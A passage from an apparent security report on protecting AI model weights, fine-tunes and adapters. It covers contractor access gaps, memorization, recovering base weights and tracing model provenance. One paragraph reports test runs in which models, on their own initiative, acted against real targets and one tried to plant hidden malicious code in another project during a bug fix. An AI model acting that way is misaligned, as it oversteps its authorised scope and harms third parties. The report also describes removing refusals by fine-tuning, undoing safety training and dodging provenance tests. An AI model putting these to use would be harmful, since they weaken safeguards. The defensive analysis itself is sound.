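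The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview with no biological classifiers to block dangerous answers. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights or reached customer data. That month, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story, possibly about the same event, that a group including an Anthropic contractor had reached the model partly by guessing where the company had put it.

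The contractors did not have a reduced-refusal version. The missing classifiers were separate programs, so the model presumably kept whatever refusals it had learned in training. If the key had led to a helpful-only model, those refusals would have been missing too.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi thinks it unlikely that anyone used the key to work on biological weapons and worries far more about distillation. Distillation does seem the greater concern, because a program with an unmonitored key could reach Anthropic's threshold of roughly 10,000 transcripts in much less than two weeks.

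Anthropic disclosed a second, much larger failure on the same platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from human-feedback contractors. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The outside companies had vetted these people, and Anthropic concedes that many of those companies could not have screened out even an attacker with basic technical training. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have flagged.

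Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 conversations. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's staff and 378 from authorised attempts to provoke bad answers. Employees read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers real harm very unlikely but now suspects that other gaps of this kind exist. It also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

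Models can also cause trouble when authorised users run them, with no thief or dishonest employee involved. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a hacking challenge that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times in late July, with safeguards off and internet access available. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets on their own initiative. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In one of them, the model tried to add hidden malicious code to someone else's software project as part of a genuine bug fix.

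Access to a less guarded model therefore needs separate protection, with a short list of users, complete logs, keys that expire, and test environments that cannot reach the internet. The model should never share a platform with 50,000 contractors. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers in chemistry and biology, and anyone with access to that version could use it this way without stealing the weights.

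### Who holds a customer's version

An insurer that pays for a customer fine-tune usually does not have the model file, though it may think of the file as its own. Typically, the customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer then sends questions to the fine-tuned model, which stays on the provider's or a cloud company's servers. The contract may reserve that version for the customer's use without letting the customer download it. Providers often store only an adapter for each customer, but the same questions arise about who holds the adapter and who can copy it.

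| Arrangement | Who holds the file | What a theft would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, tuned on the provider's or a cloud company's service | The provider or the cloud company | The provider's model and the customer's data |
| Closed model, installed on the customer's premises | The customer | The provider's model and the customer's data |
| Open model, tuned by the customer | The customer | The customer's data |

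In the second arrangement, the provider's most valuable asset is only as safe as the insurer's computer room, unless special hardware keeps part of the model locked. In the last arrangement, the base model is already public, so the developer would lose nothing if it were stolen, and the insurer can decide how much protection to use by considering only its letters.

How much capability a customer fine-tune contains depends on which models the provider opens to customers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared their offers in November 2025:

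| Company | Leading model at the time | Models customers could fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon Bedrock |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 in three sizes, and o4-mini |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller Gemini models |

The companies have since replaced all of these leading models, so the table is a poor guide to what they offer now. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI offered only older or smaller models for fine-tuning, so a stolen fine-tune would not have contained their best work. Google offered its leading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so each full copy tuned for a customer was as sensitive as the original.

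A year later, the best open models have almost certainly overtaken GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku in general ability. A thief who stole a customer's fine-tuned version of either would gain little from the model itself, so the main thing to protect would be the customer's data.

### Customers who weaken the safeguards

A customer with permission to fine-tune a closed model might use it to remove refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) therefore argues against restricting weights, on the grounds that keeping them secret does not remove the danger from fine-tuning. It cites a 2024 demonstration on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open one.

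GPT-3.5 Turbo is a very old model, and the argument omits what a provider can still do when fine-tuning happens on its own servers. The provider can inspect the training examples, test the result before the customer can use it, keep its classifiers running, and delete the file. The Future of Life Institute records safety measures on both Anthropic's and Google's fine-tuning services. None of these measures would hinder someone who had taken the weights. The argument is therefore a good reason to supervise customers' fine-tuning but a weak reason to guard weights less.

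*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that honest customers can weaken a model's safety training by accident, so they need supervision too. The insurer's letters contain nothing dangerous, but the model may become less ready to refuse after being trained to write a letter whenever asked. The provider therefore needs to retest the model's refusals before the insurer's staff start using it.

### What the model remembers of the customer's data

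A fine-tuned model can repeat passages from its training data, sometimes word for word. In the unlearning experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one model still scored highly on word-for-word recall of the Harry Potter novels after it was treated to forget them and its weights were rounded to 4 bits. Famous novels are an extreme case, because they are quoted all over the web and a model may already know parts of them before fine-tuning. An insurer's letters are not on the web, but models remember repeated text best, so a model fine-tuned on them will probably memorize the standard paragraphs that appear in every letter. Those paragraphs are the least private part. The greater concern is a claimant's name or diagnosis that occurs in several letters about the same claim, which the model may also memorize.

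No single percentage carries over from one customer's version to another, because recall depends on the size of the model, on how often each passage occurs, and on how many times the training went through the data. The provider can measure it for a particular file by planting something to look for. Suppose it adds a letter with a made-up nine-digit policy number to the training data. There are a billion such numbers. After training, it ranks them by how likely the model is to write each one in that letter, or estimates the ranking from a sample. The result is

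exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank of the planted number)

If the model has learned nothing about the planted number, the number will rank near the middle, at about 500 million, and its exposure will be about 1. If the number ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000), or about 30, and anyone with the file could recover it. Planting some numbers once and others ten times shows how much repetition affects exposure.

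A thief who holds the weights can find such details much more easily than someone who can only ask the model questions. The thief can read the exact probability of every possible next word, try millions of openings, and compare the fine-tuned version with its base model to see what the letters changed. A provider that tests for leaks only through its public service will therefore underestimate what a theft would reveal. It should test the weights directly, and repeat the test on the quantized build if its servers use one, because rounding can bring back text that a developer has tried to remove.

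The safest way to protect personal details is to keep them out of the training data. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on its letters to imitate their style can replace real names, policy numbers and diagnoses with invented ones before uploading the letters. Removing these details after training is much harder. If a claimant asks the insurer to erase a letter, deleting it from the database does not remove what the model learned from it, and unlearning may only hide that information. The dependable remedy is to fine-tune the base model again without the letter, then delete the old version and its backups. The insurer cannot do this itself if the provider holds the model file. A contract for a customer fine-tune should therefore specify who deletes what, how soon, and how the customer can check.

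## Adapters stored apart from the base model

An adapter can be less than a hundredth of its base model's size and does nothing without that model, so a developer might leave adapters out of its security policy entirely. The risk of doing so depends on who can get the base model and on how much the adapter can hold and reveal.

### How a low-rank adapter works

Most adapters follow a design that Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed in *LoRA* (2021). A language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights, called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a matrix W. A *low-rank adapter* leaves W alone and stores the change as two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

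W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, and the adapter has a *rank* of 16. B then has 16 columns, and A has 16 rows.

| Matrix | Shape | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| W | 8,192 × 8,192 | 67.1 million |
| B | 8,192 × 16 | 131,072 |
| A | 16 × 8,192 | 131,072 |
| Adapter (B and A together) | | 262,144, or 0.39% of W |

The adapter can alter every weight in W, but not independently, because each row of BA is a mixture of the same 16 rows. Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning rarely needs more freedom than this. In their tests on models up to the size of GPT-3, adapters did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

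B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. Training then adjusts only A and B, which also saves computation. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, calculates that one training pass over an N × N matrix takes 3N² multiplications in full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6NR with an adapter of rank R. For the matrix above, the adapter needs about 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

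### Separate files and merged copies

A server can keep the adapter separate and add its correction to the base model's output each time the model runs. Or the developer can add BA to W once and save the result, which is called *merging*. A merged model runs slightly faster because the server has no separate correction to calculate, but it is a complete model, as large as the base.

A separately stored adapter and a merged copy come from the same training run and behave almost identically, but they need very different protection. A merged copy is a full customer fine-tune and needs at least the same level of protection as its parent model. A policy that gives lighter protection to "LoRA models" would also cover merged copies, so it should refer to adapters stored separately.

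Merging is also reversible. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting the adapter's update, BA, from the merged weights gives back the base weights, W. Someone who has a merged copy and its adapter can therefore recover the base model.

### Is an adapter harmless by itself?

While the base model is secret, an adapter alone is of little use, because its numbers are corrections to that model's particular weights. According to *Cross-LoRA* (2025), an adapter trained for one model cannot be applied directly to another.

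Several researchers have tried to make adapters work with other models so that customers can keep them when a provider replaces a model. *Cross-LoRA* proposes moving an adapter to a different language model without the training data or further training. It aligns the two models' weights, so a thief would apparently still need the original base. *GRAFT* (2026) describes two other approaches. One uses the original model and adapter together to train a new adapter. The other works only if the adapter's maker designed it to be portable. *GRAFT* itself uses an adapter from one model as the starting point for training another on a new task, which requires data for that task. These methods could give a thief a head start, but none of them can recreate the customer's working model from the adapter alone.

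The claim fails when the base model is public. Suppose a security company fine-tunes Kimi K3.1 Pro on its private collection of working attacks and saves the result as an adapter. Anyone can download Kimi, so a thief who steals the adapter can recreate the finished model. The company should therefore run its worst-case test on the adapter and Kimi together. An adapter that only teaches a house style will add almost no danger to the public model.

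| What the outsider already has | What the stolen adapter adds |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | A few clues about the training data |
| A different model | Perhaps a head start on further training |
| The same base model, public or stolen | The finished version |
| A merged copy of the same version | The base model, by subtraction |

If the base model is public, an outsider may be able to copy an adapter without stealing its file. *VeilTune* (2026) examined cryptographic protocols for training a private adapter with the help of a data owner who is not supposed to obtain it. Under every protocol tested, the data owner could build a close copy from values that the protocol openly reveals. On the hardest of four tasks, the copy agreed with the real adapter on 83% to 93% of inputs, compared with at most 72% for the data owner's local model. The base was RoBERTa-large, an old and very small language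 model, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

### How much a small adapter can hold

An adapter can be worth stealing even though its file is small. Thinking Machines Lab trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on models from Meta and Alibaba. On small and medium-sized sets of examples, adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning, provided that the researchers applied them to all the model's layers. On larger sets, low-rank adapters fell behind as they ran out of capacity.

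According to the company, a network can store about 2 bits of information per weight, and memorising ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token. If the imaginary insurer fine-tuned on 5,000 letters of 400 tokens each, memorising all 2 million tokens would take at most about 2 million bits. An adapter with 1 million weights could hold that much, and a rank-16 adapter for just four matrices of the size above has slightly more weights than that. So even a small adapter could have memorised the letters, though it won't necessarily have done so.

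Adapters are less suited to teaching a model a whole new field. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared them with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, in some cases using about 20 billion tokens of additional text. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that adapters do worse with training sets of that kind.

Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity, because in the simplest case each attempt supplies only about 1 bit of information (right or wrong). Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the training could supply at most about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for that model contains 3 million weights, and it matched full fine-tuning.

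*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further, using reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, for a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model. The model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked answers instead raised it to only 83%. On a broader set of six mathematics tests, training 196 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 53.2%, while retraining all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

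Thirteen numbers are too few to store a mathematics course. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. They also found that larger models needed smaller updates. Their results cover only mathematics, and the Alibaba models may have been trained on similar problems. Meta's models needed roughly ten times as many numbers to reach the same performance.

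If the explanation is right, most of the ability comes from the base model, which is a reason to guard a secret base much more heavily than its adapters. It also means that a tiny adapter might bring out a dangerous ability that a public base already has in some form. A developer should therefore test the base and adapter together, regardless of the adapter's size.

Limits on outgoing data offer adapters little protection because adapters can be so small. For a trillion-parameter model, an adapter with 1% as many weights takes up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Under the limit in the earlier example, an attacker would need 30 days to copy out the full model but only about seven hours to copy out this adapter. A 26-byte adapter, about as long as an email address, would take less than a second.

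### What an adapter reveals about its training data

Even an adapter that nobody can run may reveal something about the data used to train it. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to read adapters' weights directly, without running the base model. For adapters that teach an image generator about faces, the program inferred features of the training photographs with an AUC of 0.90. AUC is the chance that the program ranks a true case above a false one, so guessing gets 0.5. For language-model adapters trained on texts expressing particular emotions, the AUC was 0.61. The program was much better at judging quality, and predicted adapters' scores on a science test to within about a third of a percentage point on average.

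*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) examined whether an adapter reveals the general subject of its training data. Rane made 36 adapters for a small Alibaba model, using 18 datasets in five areas: medicine, programming, mathematics, foreign languages and stories. Rane then tested whether a classifier could identify the area of an adapter whose dataset it had never seen.

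| What the classifier could examine | Correct area |
|---|---|
| Adapter's weights | 42% |
| Internal activations, with the base model running | 61% |
| Answers to neutral questions, with the base model running | 64% |
| Guessing | 20% |

The result from weights alone is uncertain. Once Rane allowed for the small number of datasets, the plausible range was 19% to 64%, which includes the rate expected from guessing. But when the classifier had seen another adapter trained on the same dataset, it recognised the dataset from the weights every time, even when the two training runs used largely different examples from it.

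Both studies trained their classifiers on many labelled adapters for the same base model. A thief who takes one adapter for a secret model has no such collection, so these results probably overstate what that thief could learn. Someone who steals a provider's whole store of adapters, with the customers' names attached, could learn much more.

An outsider who has the base model can also try to determine whether a particular record, such as a person's medical file, was in the adapter's training data. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen methods for this and reached an AUC of up to 0.775, on an adapter trained on medical exam questions. That is well short of certainty about any one record. The methods consistently worked better when they compared the adapted model with its base, so a public base increases the privacy risk as well as making the adapter usable.

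*Dropout*, which randomly ignores parts of the adapter during training, reduced the leak and kept the model useful. So did leaving certain parts of the model without an adapter. Two standard techniques, weight decay and differential privacy, failed to protect the data while keeping the model useful.

### When several fine-tunes reveal their base

Merged copies carry a different risk, because several copies fine-tuned from the same model with low-rank adapters can together reveal the original weights, even to an outsider who has none of the adapters. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) demonstrated this by recovering an image classifier and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost exactly from five fine-tunes each. For Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, the attack used 8 or 12, depending on the type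 of fine-tuning.

The method requires enough low-rank fine-tunes of the same base model, with the adapters merged into the weights. It does not cover fully fine-tuned models, which Horwitz and colleagues consider probably the hardest case. In 2024 they knew of no defence against the method. No one seems to have published a demonstration on a current frontier model, and many of these are more than a hundred times the size of Mistral-7B. Size alone may not prevent the method from working, since it treats each layer separately and took only minutes on Mistral-7B.

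A thief with several merged copies would gain little general ability by recovering the base model, because each copy is already a complete model. But recovery can undo whatever the adapters changed. In one of the Mistral experiments, it reversed the model's training to follow human preferences. A thief with the exact base model could also run any separate adapter made for it.

This is the technical counterpart of compilation in document classification. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model for hospitals, uses an adapter to remove dangerous biological knowledge from each, merges the adapters into the weights, and guards these versions less closely than the parent model. One stolen copy might reveal little, but a thief with several could recover the parent model, including the removed knowledge. The developer should therefore decide how to protect all ten together.

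The developer could also remove the knowledge once, by full fine-tuning, and build every hospital's version from the treated model. The method recovers only the model the adapters started from, so it should then recover the treated model instead of the parent. The developer would still have to check that the removal survives rounding and further training.

### Serving many customers from one base

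Separate adapters can greatly reduce the number of full copies a developer has to guard. Hu and colleagues calculated that GPT-3's weights took 350 gigabytes, while one of their adapters for it took 35 megabytes. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a more cautious adapter size of about 1% of the model's, which the last two rows below use.

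| Versions | Base plus separate adapters | Merged copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 versions of GPT-3 | 354 GB | 35 TB |
| 500 versions of a 200-billion-parameter model at 8 bits | 1.2 TB | 100 TB |
| 1,000 versions of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits | 11 TB | 1,000 TB |

The developer still needs copies of the base model on enough servers to handle the traffic, but it no longer needs another full copy for each new customer.

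The software for this has existed for several years. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does the base model's large calculation for many customers' requests at once, then adds each customer's small correction. It keeps all the adapters in the server's main memory and moves the ones it needs onto the chip. It could serve thousands of adapters from a single chip and handled up to four times as many requests as a popular alternative with basic adapter support. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public website that served 25 versions of Mistral-7B to thousands of users from one chip.

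Jaiswal and colleagues, at Microsoft and the University of Illinois, studied a week of real traffic in October 2025 at an unnamed company with more than a thousand adapters in use. When a server handled rank-8 and rank-128 adapters together, the slowest 5% of rank-8 requests took at least 84% longer to return their first word than on a server with only rank-8 adapters. Grouping adapters more carefully met the same speed targets with up to 50% fewer chips than existing systems needed.

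For one of the company's models, five adapters received over 70% of the requests. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest merging such popular adapters into the base model and giving each merged version its own servers. That makes sense for speed, but each merged version is another full model to protect, so the security team should know before engineers create one.

Shared serving also loads adapters into memory alongside the base model they need to work, even if they are stored separately. An intruder who takes over a server could then get the base model and many customers' adapters at once. Company X already keeps only some of its adapters on each server because memory is limited. A developer could do the same for security, keeping its most sensitive customers' adapters on separate machines.

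Separate storage also makes it easier to delete a customer's version. If the insurer leaves, the provider can erase one small file and its backups without changing the base model, which was never trained on the insurer's letters. Replacing the base model is harder because, as *Cross-LoRA* points out, the old adapters normally need retraining, so someone has to keep the training data. Whoever keeps the letters should protect them at least as well as the adapter, because a thief can read them far more easily.

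## How the number of protected files grows, and how it is tracked

Separate adapters let one base model serve many customers without adding many large files. Most other decisions about running a model add full copies, and a thief needs only one. A developer's *protected set* is all the files it must guard at a given security level, counting every stored copy.

### A simple count

Multiplying four numbers gives a rough size for the largest part of the protected set:

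stored sets = model versions × hardware platforms × precisions × storage sites

A stored set is one complete copy of a model's weights at one site. Suppose the imaginary developer runs three versions of its trillion-parameter model: the public one, a reduced-refusal version for vetted users, and a merged copy for the insurer. It prepares each version for three kinds of chip, at both 16 bits and 4 bits, and stores each result at ten sites. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 180 stored sets. Only 18 are distinct, and the rest are duplicates at other sites.

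Now suppose that each set has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, and that the leaks are independent, meaning that a leak at one site has no bearing on the others. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰ ≈ 16%

The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the assumption of independence is certainly false. The sites probably share a login system, encryption software and some of the same administrators. An intruder with the right administrator's password might reach all 180 sets at once, while a better login system makes every set safer at the same time. The result depends heavily on how much the copies share, even if each one's own risk stays at 0.1%:

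| How the leaks are related | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| All the copies leak together or none do | 0.1% |
| Half of each copy's risk comes from one shared control | about 9% |
| Every copy leaks independently | about 16% |
| No two copies ever leak in the same year | 18% |

The count is still useful because two limits hold however the leaks are related:

risk of the worst copy ≤ chance of at least one leak ≤ sum of all the copies' risks

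The lower limit matters most in practice. Suppose 179 copies are well guarded, with a risk of 0.01% each, and a researcher has left one more on a badly protected server, where its risk is 5%. The overall risk is then at least 5%, however well the other 179 are guarded. Moving the stray copy to a server as well guarded as theirs would cut the overall risk to 1.8% at most. When several files are equally sensitive, they are therefore only as well protected as the least guarded copy, and a deliberate thief makes this worse by looking for that copy.

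### Several kinds of chip

The three hardware platforms in the example are realistic. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, according to its September 2025 postmortem on bugs that had made some of Claude's answers worse (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). Each platform needs its own optimisations, and Anthropic sets strict standards to keep the results equivalent. The bugs affected requests to at least four models (Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5). If all four ran on all three platforms, there would be 12 combinations.

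One of the bugs was in the compiler, the software that translates a model's calculations into instructions for Google's chips. The programmer Willison (2025), commenting on the postmortem, admitted he had not appreciated how much complexity the mix of platforms adds.

One set of files can serve three kinds of chip, because software can convert the weights each time it loads them. But converting a trillion weights takes time, and chips differ in the number formats they handle well, so engineers have good reasons to save a converted copy.

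Building a model at several precisions also increases the number of files, as with Nemotron 3.5 Super and the large model in *K2-Horizon*. The three *K2-Horizon* builds together take up about 1,280 GiB, nearly twice as much as the 16-bit original alone.

The number of sites is probably growing too. In April 2026, Fortune quoted an Anthropic statement that an expanded partnership with Amazon and Google would bring significant new capacity within months. New capacity usually puts the weights on more machines, and often in more buildings.

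### Files that are easy to forget

The count of 180 covers only the models that customers use. Training and serving these models produces other files, which a security team may overlook because nobody thinks of them as products.

| File | Why the developer makes it | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | To resume training after a failure | From a late one, nearly the finished model |
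| Draft model | To speed up a larger model's writing | A small student of the larger model |
| Reward model | To score answers during reinforcement learning | A ready-made grader, and often most of a large model |
| Stored teacher outputs | To train students | Better training data than customers can buy |

A checkpoint can be much larger than the finished model. With a common training method, it stores three 32-bit numbers for every weight: the weight itself and two running averages that guide the next training step. For a trillion-parameter model, that comes to 12 TB. The size offers little protection, because a thief who can run a program on the storage server can discard the averages and round the weights, leaving 2 TB or less to copy out.

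A *draft model* is a small model that guesses the next several words, so that the large model can check all the guesses in one step instead of writing each word separately. If the large model gives a guessed word the probability p and the draft model gave it q, the server accepts the guess with probability

min(1, p ÷ q)

In the earlier example, the student was completing "She poured the tea into a". The server would always accept "cup" and "mug", because the teacher considers them more likely than the student does. It would accept "hat" only 0.02 ÷ 0.30, or about 7%, of the time. Overall, it would accept 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 72% of the student's guesses. When it rejects one, it picks a replacement so that the final text is exactly as probable as if the teacher had written it alone.

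A high acceptance rate saves money, which gives developers a reason to distil the draft model from the large one. A high rate doesn't prove that the draft model is dangerous, since most words in a text are easy to guess. The developer should test the draft model like any other student model. The draft model also has to run beside the large model, so every site that serves the large model will usually hold a copy of both.

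Developers often make a reward model by fine-tuning a large language model to give a score instead of a written answer. Further training could restore much of the original model's ability to write, as it could for a misuse classifier made this way. A thief could also use the reward model unchanged to grade a rival model's outputs.

### Registers and lineage records

A developer has to know where all these copies are before it can protect them. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to keep a secure internal register of all the devices and locations that hold model weights. The chapter's passage on serious incidents also explains that companies cannot leave record-keeping until something goes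 wrong, because by then the relevant information may be scattered, lost or overwritten.

A register of weights will not include stored teacher outputs, so a developer should add those separately.

The register gives a copy's location but not its sensitivity. For that, the developer needs a *lineage record*, which states which model each file came from and how the developer made it. An inventory of model categories, such as Anthropic's (see the next section), is a good start, but a category does not identify the parent of a particular file. In the example, the register would have 180 entries and there would be 18 lineage records. One of them might read:

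| Field | Entry for the insurer's 4-bit build |
|---|---|
| Parent | The insurer's merged 16-bit version |
| Method | Rounded to 4 bits after training, with the software version |
| New training data | None; the parent's record lists the insurer's letters |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Date and results, including results after further training |
| Other sensitive contents | Personal details of claimants |
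| Expiry | End of the insurer's contract |

Some files' records need to list more than one parent. A distilled model has a teacher and usually also a model whose weights it started from, and each can pass on something that needs protection.

These records let a developer act on all the descendants of a model at once. If the insurer asks for its data to be erased, the developer can find every build made from the fine-tuned version. If a new test shows that the parent model is better at hacking than previously thought, the developer can review every file that may share that ability.

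Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, has no such rule. Publishers can name a model's parent, but this is optional and nobody checks it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the site's models named no parent. A single company can track its models much better, because it can refuse to store any weight file that lacks a record.

### Hashes and signatures

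File names are easy to change, so a register usually identifies each file by its *hash*, a number that a program calculates from every bit of the file. A hash made with the common SHA-256 method is 256 bits long, whatever the size of the file. Identical files always have the same hash, and in practice different files never do. A security team can therefore hash every large file on its network and compare the results with the hashes of the models it protects.

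This search finds only exact copies. In the earlier example of rounding, the original file stored the weights 0.42, −0.13, 0.07 and −0.70, while the 4-bit file stored the integers 4, −1, 1 and −7 with a scale. The two sets of weights are nearly the same, but their bits differ, so their hashes are unrelated. Changing one weight very slightly or saving the same weights in another file format also produces an unrelated hash. The developer must therefore record a separate hash for each build when the build is made. If an engineer makes a 4-bit build without recording its hash, a search by hash will not find it.

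A *digital signature* identifies who made a file, which a hash does not. The maker signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. A model usually consists of many files, so the format lists the hash of each one and applies a single signature to the whole list. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the model's files don't need to change.

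Another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that the maker must sign every model separately, including those made by fine-tuning, distillation or quantization. The parent's signature cannot cover a derived model, because the two have different hashes. A separate signed statement provides the link to the parent, recording who made the derived model, by what process and from what inputs. In 2025 the foundation's software could sign the files, but its developers were still planning support for these statements.

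CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again on publication, because a dishonest employee could alter it in between. A signature proves only who made a statement, and the statement may still be false. Signing also doesn't prevent theft, because a thief can run the weights without the signature file.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more detailed record for quantized builds, containing the hashes of the parent and the build, the software that did the rounding, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. For the block of four weights above, the largest error is 0.03 and the mean squared error is 0.00055. An unusually large error in one layer could mean that someone tampered with the weights during rounding. This check could not work for a distilled student, because its weights do not correspond to its teacher's. The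 proposal is one person's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and that version expired in October 2026.

### Comparing weights

If a file has no records, such as a model found on an internal server or a public website, the developer has to test whether it was derived from one of the developer's own models.

If the developer has both sets of weights, the simplest test treats each as a long list of numbers, a and b, and calculates their *cosine similarity*:

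similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Identical lists score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. The four weights above and their rounded versions score 0.998. Bin Adil and Aamir got the same score when they compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B with its parent, and 0.003 when they compared it with an unrelated model of the same shape. Their program needed only 149 MB of the 4.4 GB file, because it compares a sample of the weights. On 15 published models with known origins, it found all 13 parents in its database and reported no false matches in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent. If those comparisons were independent, the false-match rate could still be as high as 3%.

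A similarity score between two models is hard to interpret without scores for unrelated models. In July 2025, an anonymous group accused Huawei of basing its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. A measure of variation in the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927 across their layers. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over this number for days until they saw that unrelated pairs scored between about 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the accusation.

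Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built the comparison into the test itself. Inside each layer, a model has thousands of hidden units, whose order makes no difference to its output. If two models started from separate random weights, the order of the units in one is unrelated to the order in the other. The test measures the similarity of the two models, shuffles the units of one of them T times, and measures again after each shuffle. If k of the shuffled versions are at least as similar to the other model as the original was, then

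p = (1 + k) ÷ (T + 1)

The p-value is the chance of a result this strong if the models are unrelated. If none of 99 shuffled versions is as similar as the original, the p-value is 0.01. Zhu and colleagues also devised faster tests that can give far smaller p-values. Their tests identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models. One related pair included a model fine-tuned on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as much text as its parent's original training. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the tests correctly found no link. The tests showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, came from Meta's Llama 2.

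A thief can defeat the simple versions of these tests by shuffling the hidden units, which leaves the model working exactly as before. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid this by multiplying together the matrices on either side of the hidden units. If P is the shuffle, then

(W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in

so the shuffle cancels out. They then subtract a pattern that all trained models of this type share and compare what remains. On small language models with about 30 million parameters, this separated all 21 descendants from 24 unrelated models. The descendants included fine-tuned models, merged copies, and builds at 8 and 6 bits. Zhu and colleagues have their own test that resists shuffling, though it no longer gives exact p-values.

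Tests that compare the activity inside two models, instead of their weights, can wrongly indicate that the models share an origin. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that seven unrelated models had similarities of 0.61 to 0.80 on a common measure, although an earlier method treats anything above 0.5 as a sign of shared origin. One Alibaba model was more similar to an unrelated model than to its own fine-tuned version. Without a correction, the measure gave 0.976 for two sets of random numbers. Tang and colleagues propose comparing how the activity changes from layer to layer, and report that this separates related from unrelated models even after quantization and fine-tuning.

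### Testing a model through its replies

A thief who sells access to a stolen model will not hand over the weights, so the developer can only send it prompts and study the replies. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) sent random prompts to more than 600 models and counted how often two models began their replies with the same token. If a suspect model agreed with its supposed parent significantly more often than with any unrelated model, they classified it as a descendant. With 3,000 prompts, they found 80% to 90% of the real descendants, and 90% to 95% of the descendants they identified were real. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters, and nobody was trying to evade the test.

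*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses prompts written for a specific parent model. Each prompt makes the parent slightly more likely to output one chosen word than another, and a descendant should share most of these tendencies. Using only the replies, the test caught 87% to 96% of fine-tuned copies and 81% to 98% of quantized ones, depending on the parent, with false alarms in at most 1.5% of cases. Most of the copies it missed had lost much of their ability, so they would also matter less to a security team.

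Tests that match a model to its original can come close to failing when the model's weights are rounded to 4 bits. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares the words that models favour internally when they answer 250 fixed questions. An 8-bit build had a similarity of 0.92 to its original, and 4-bit builds had 0.82 to 0.85. The closest pair of different models had 0.81, just below the lowest 4-bit score.

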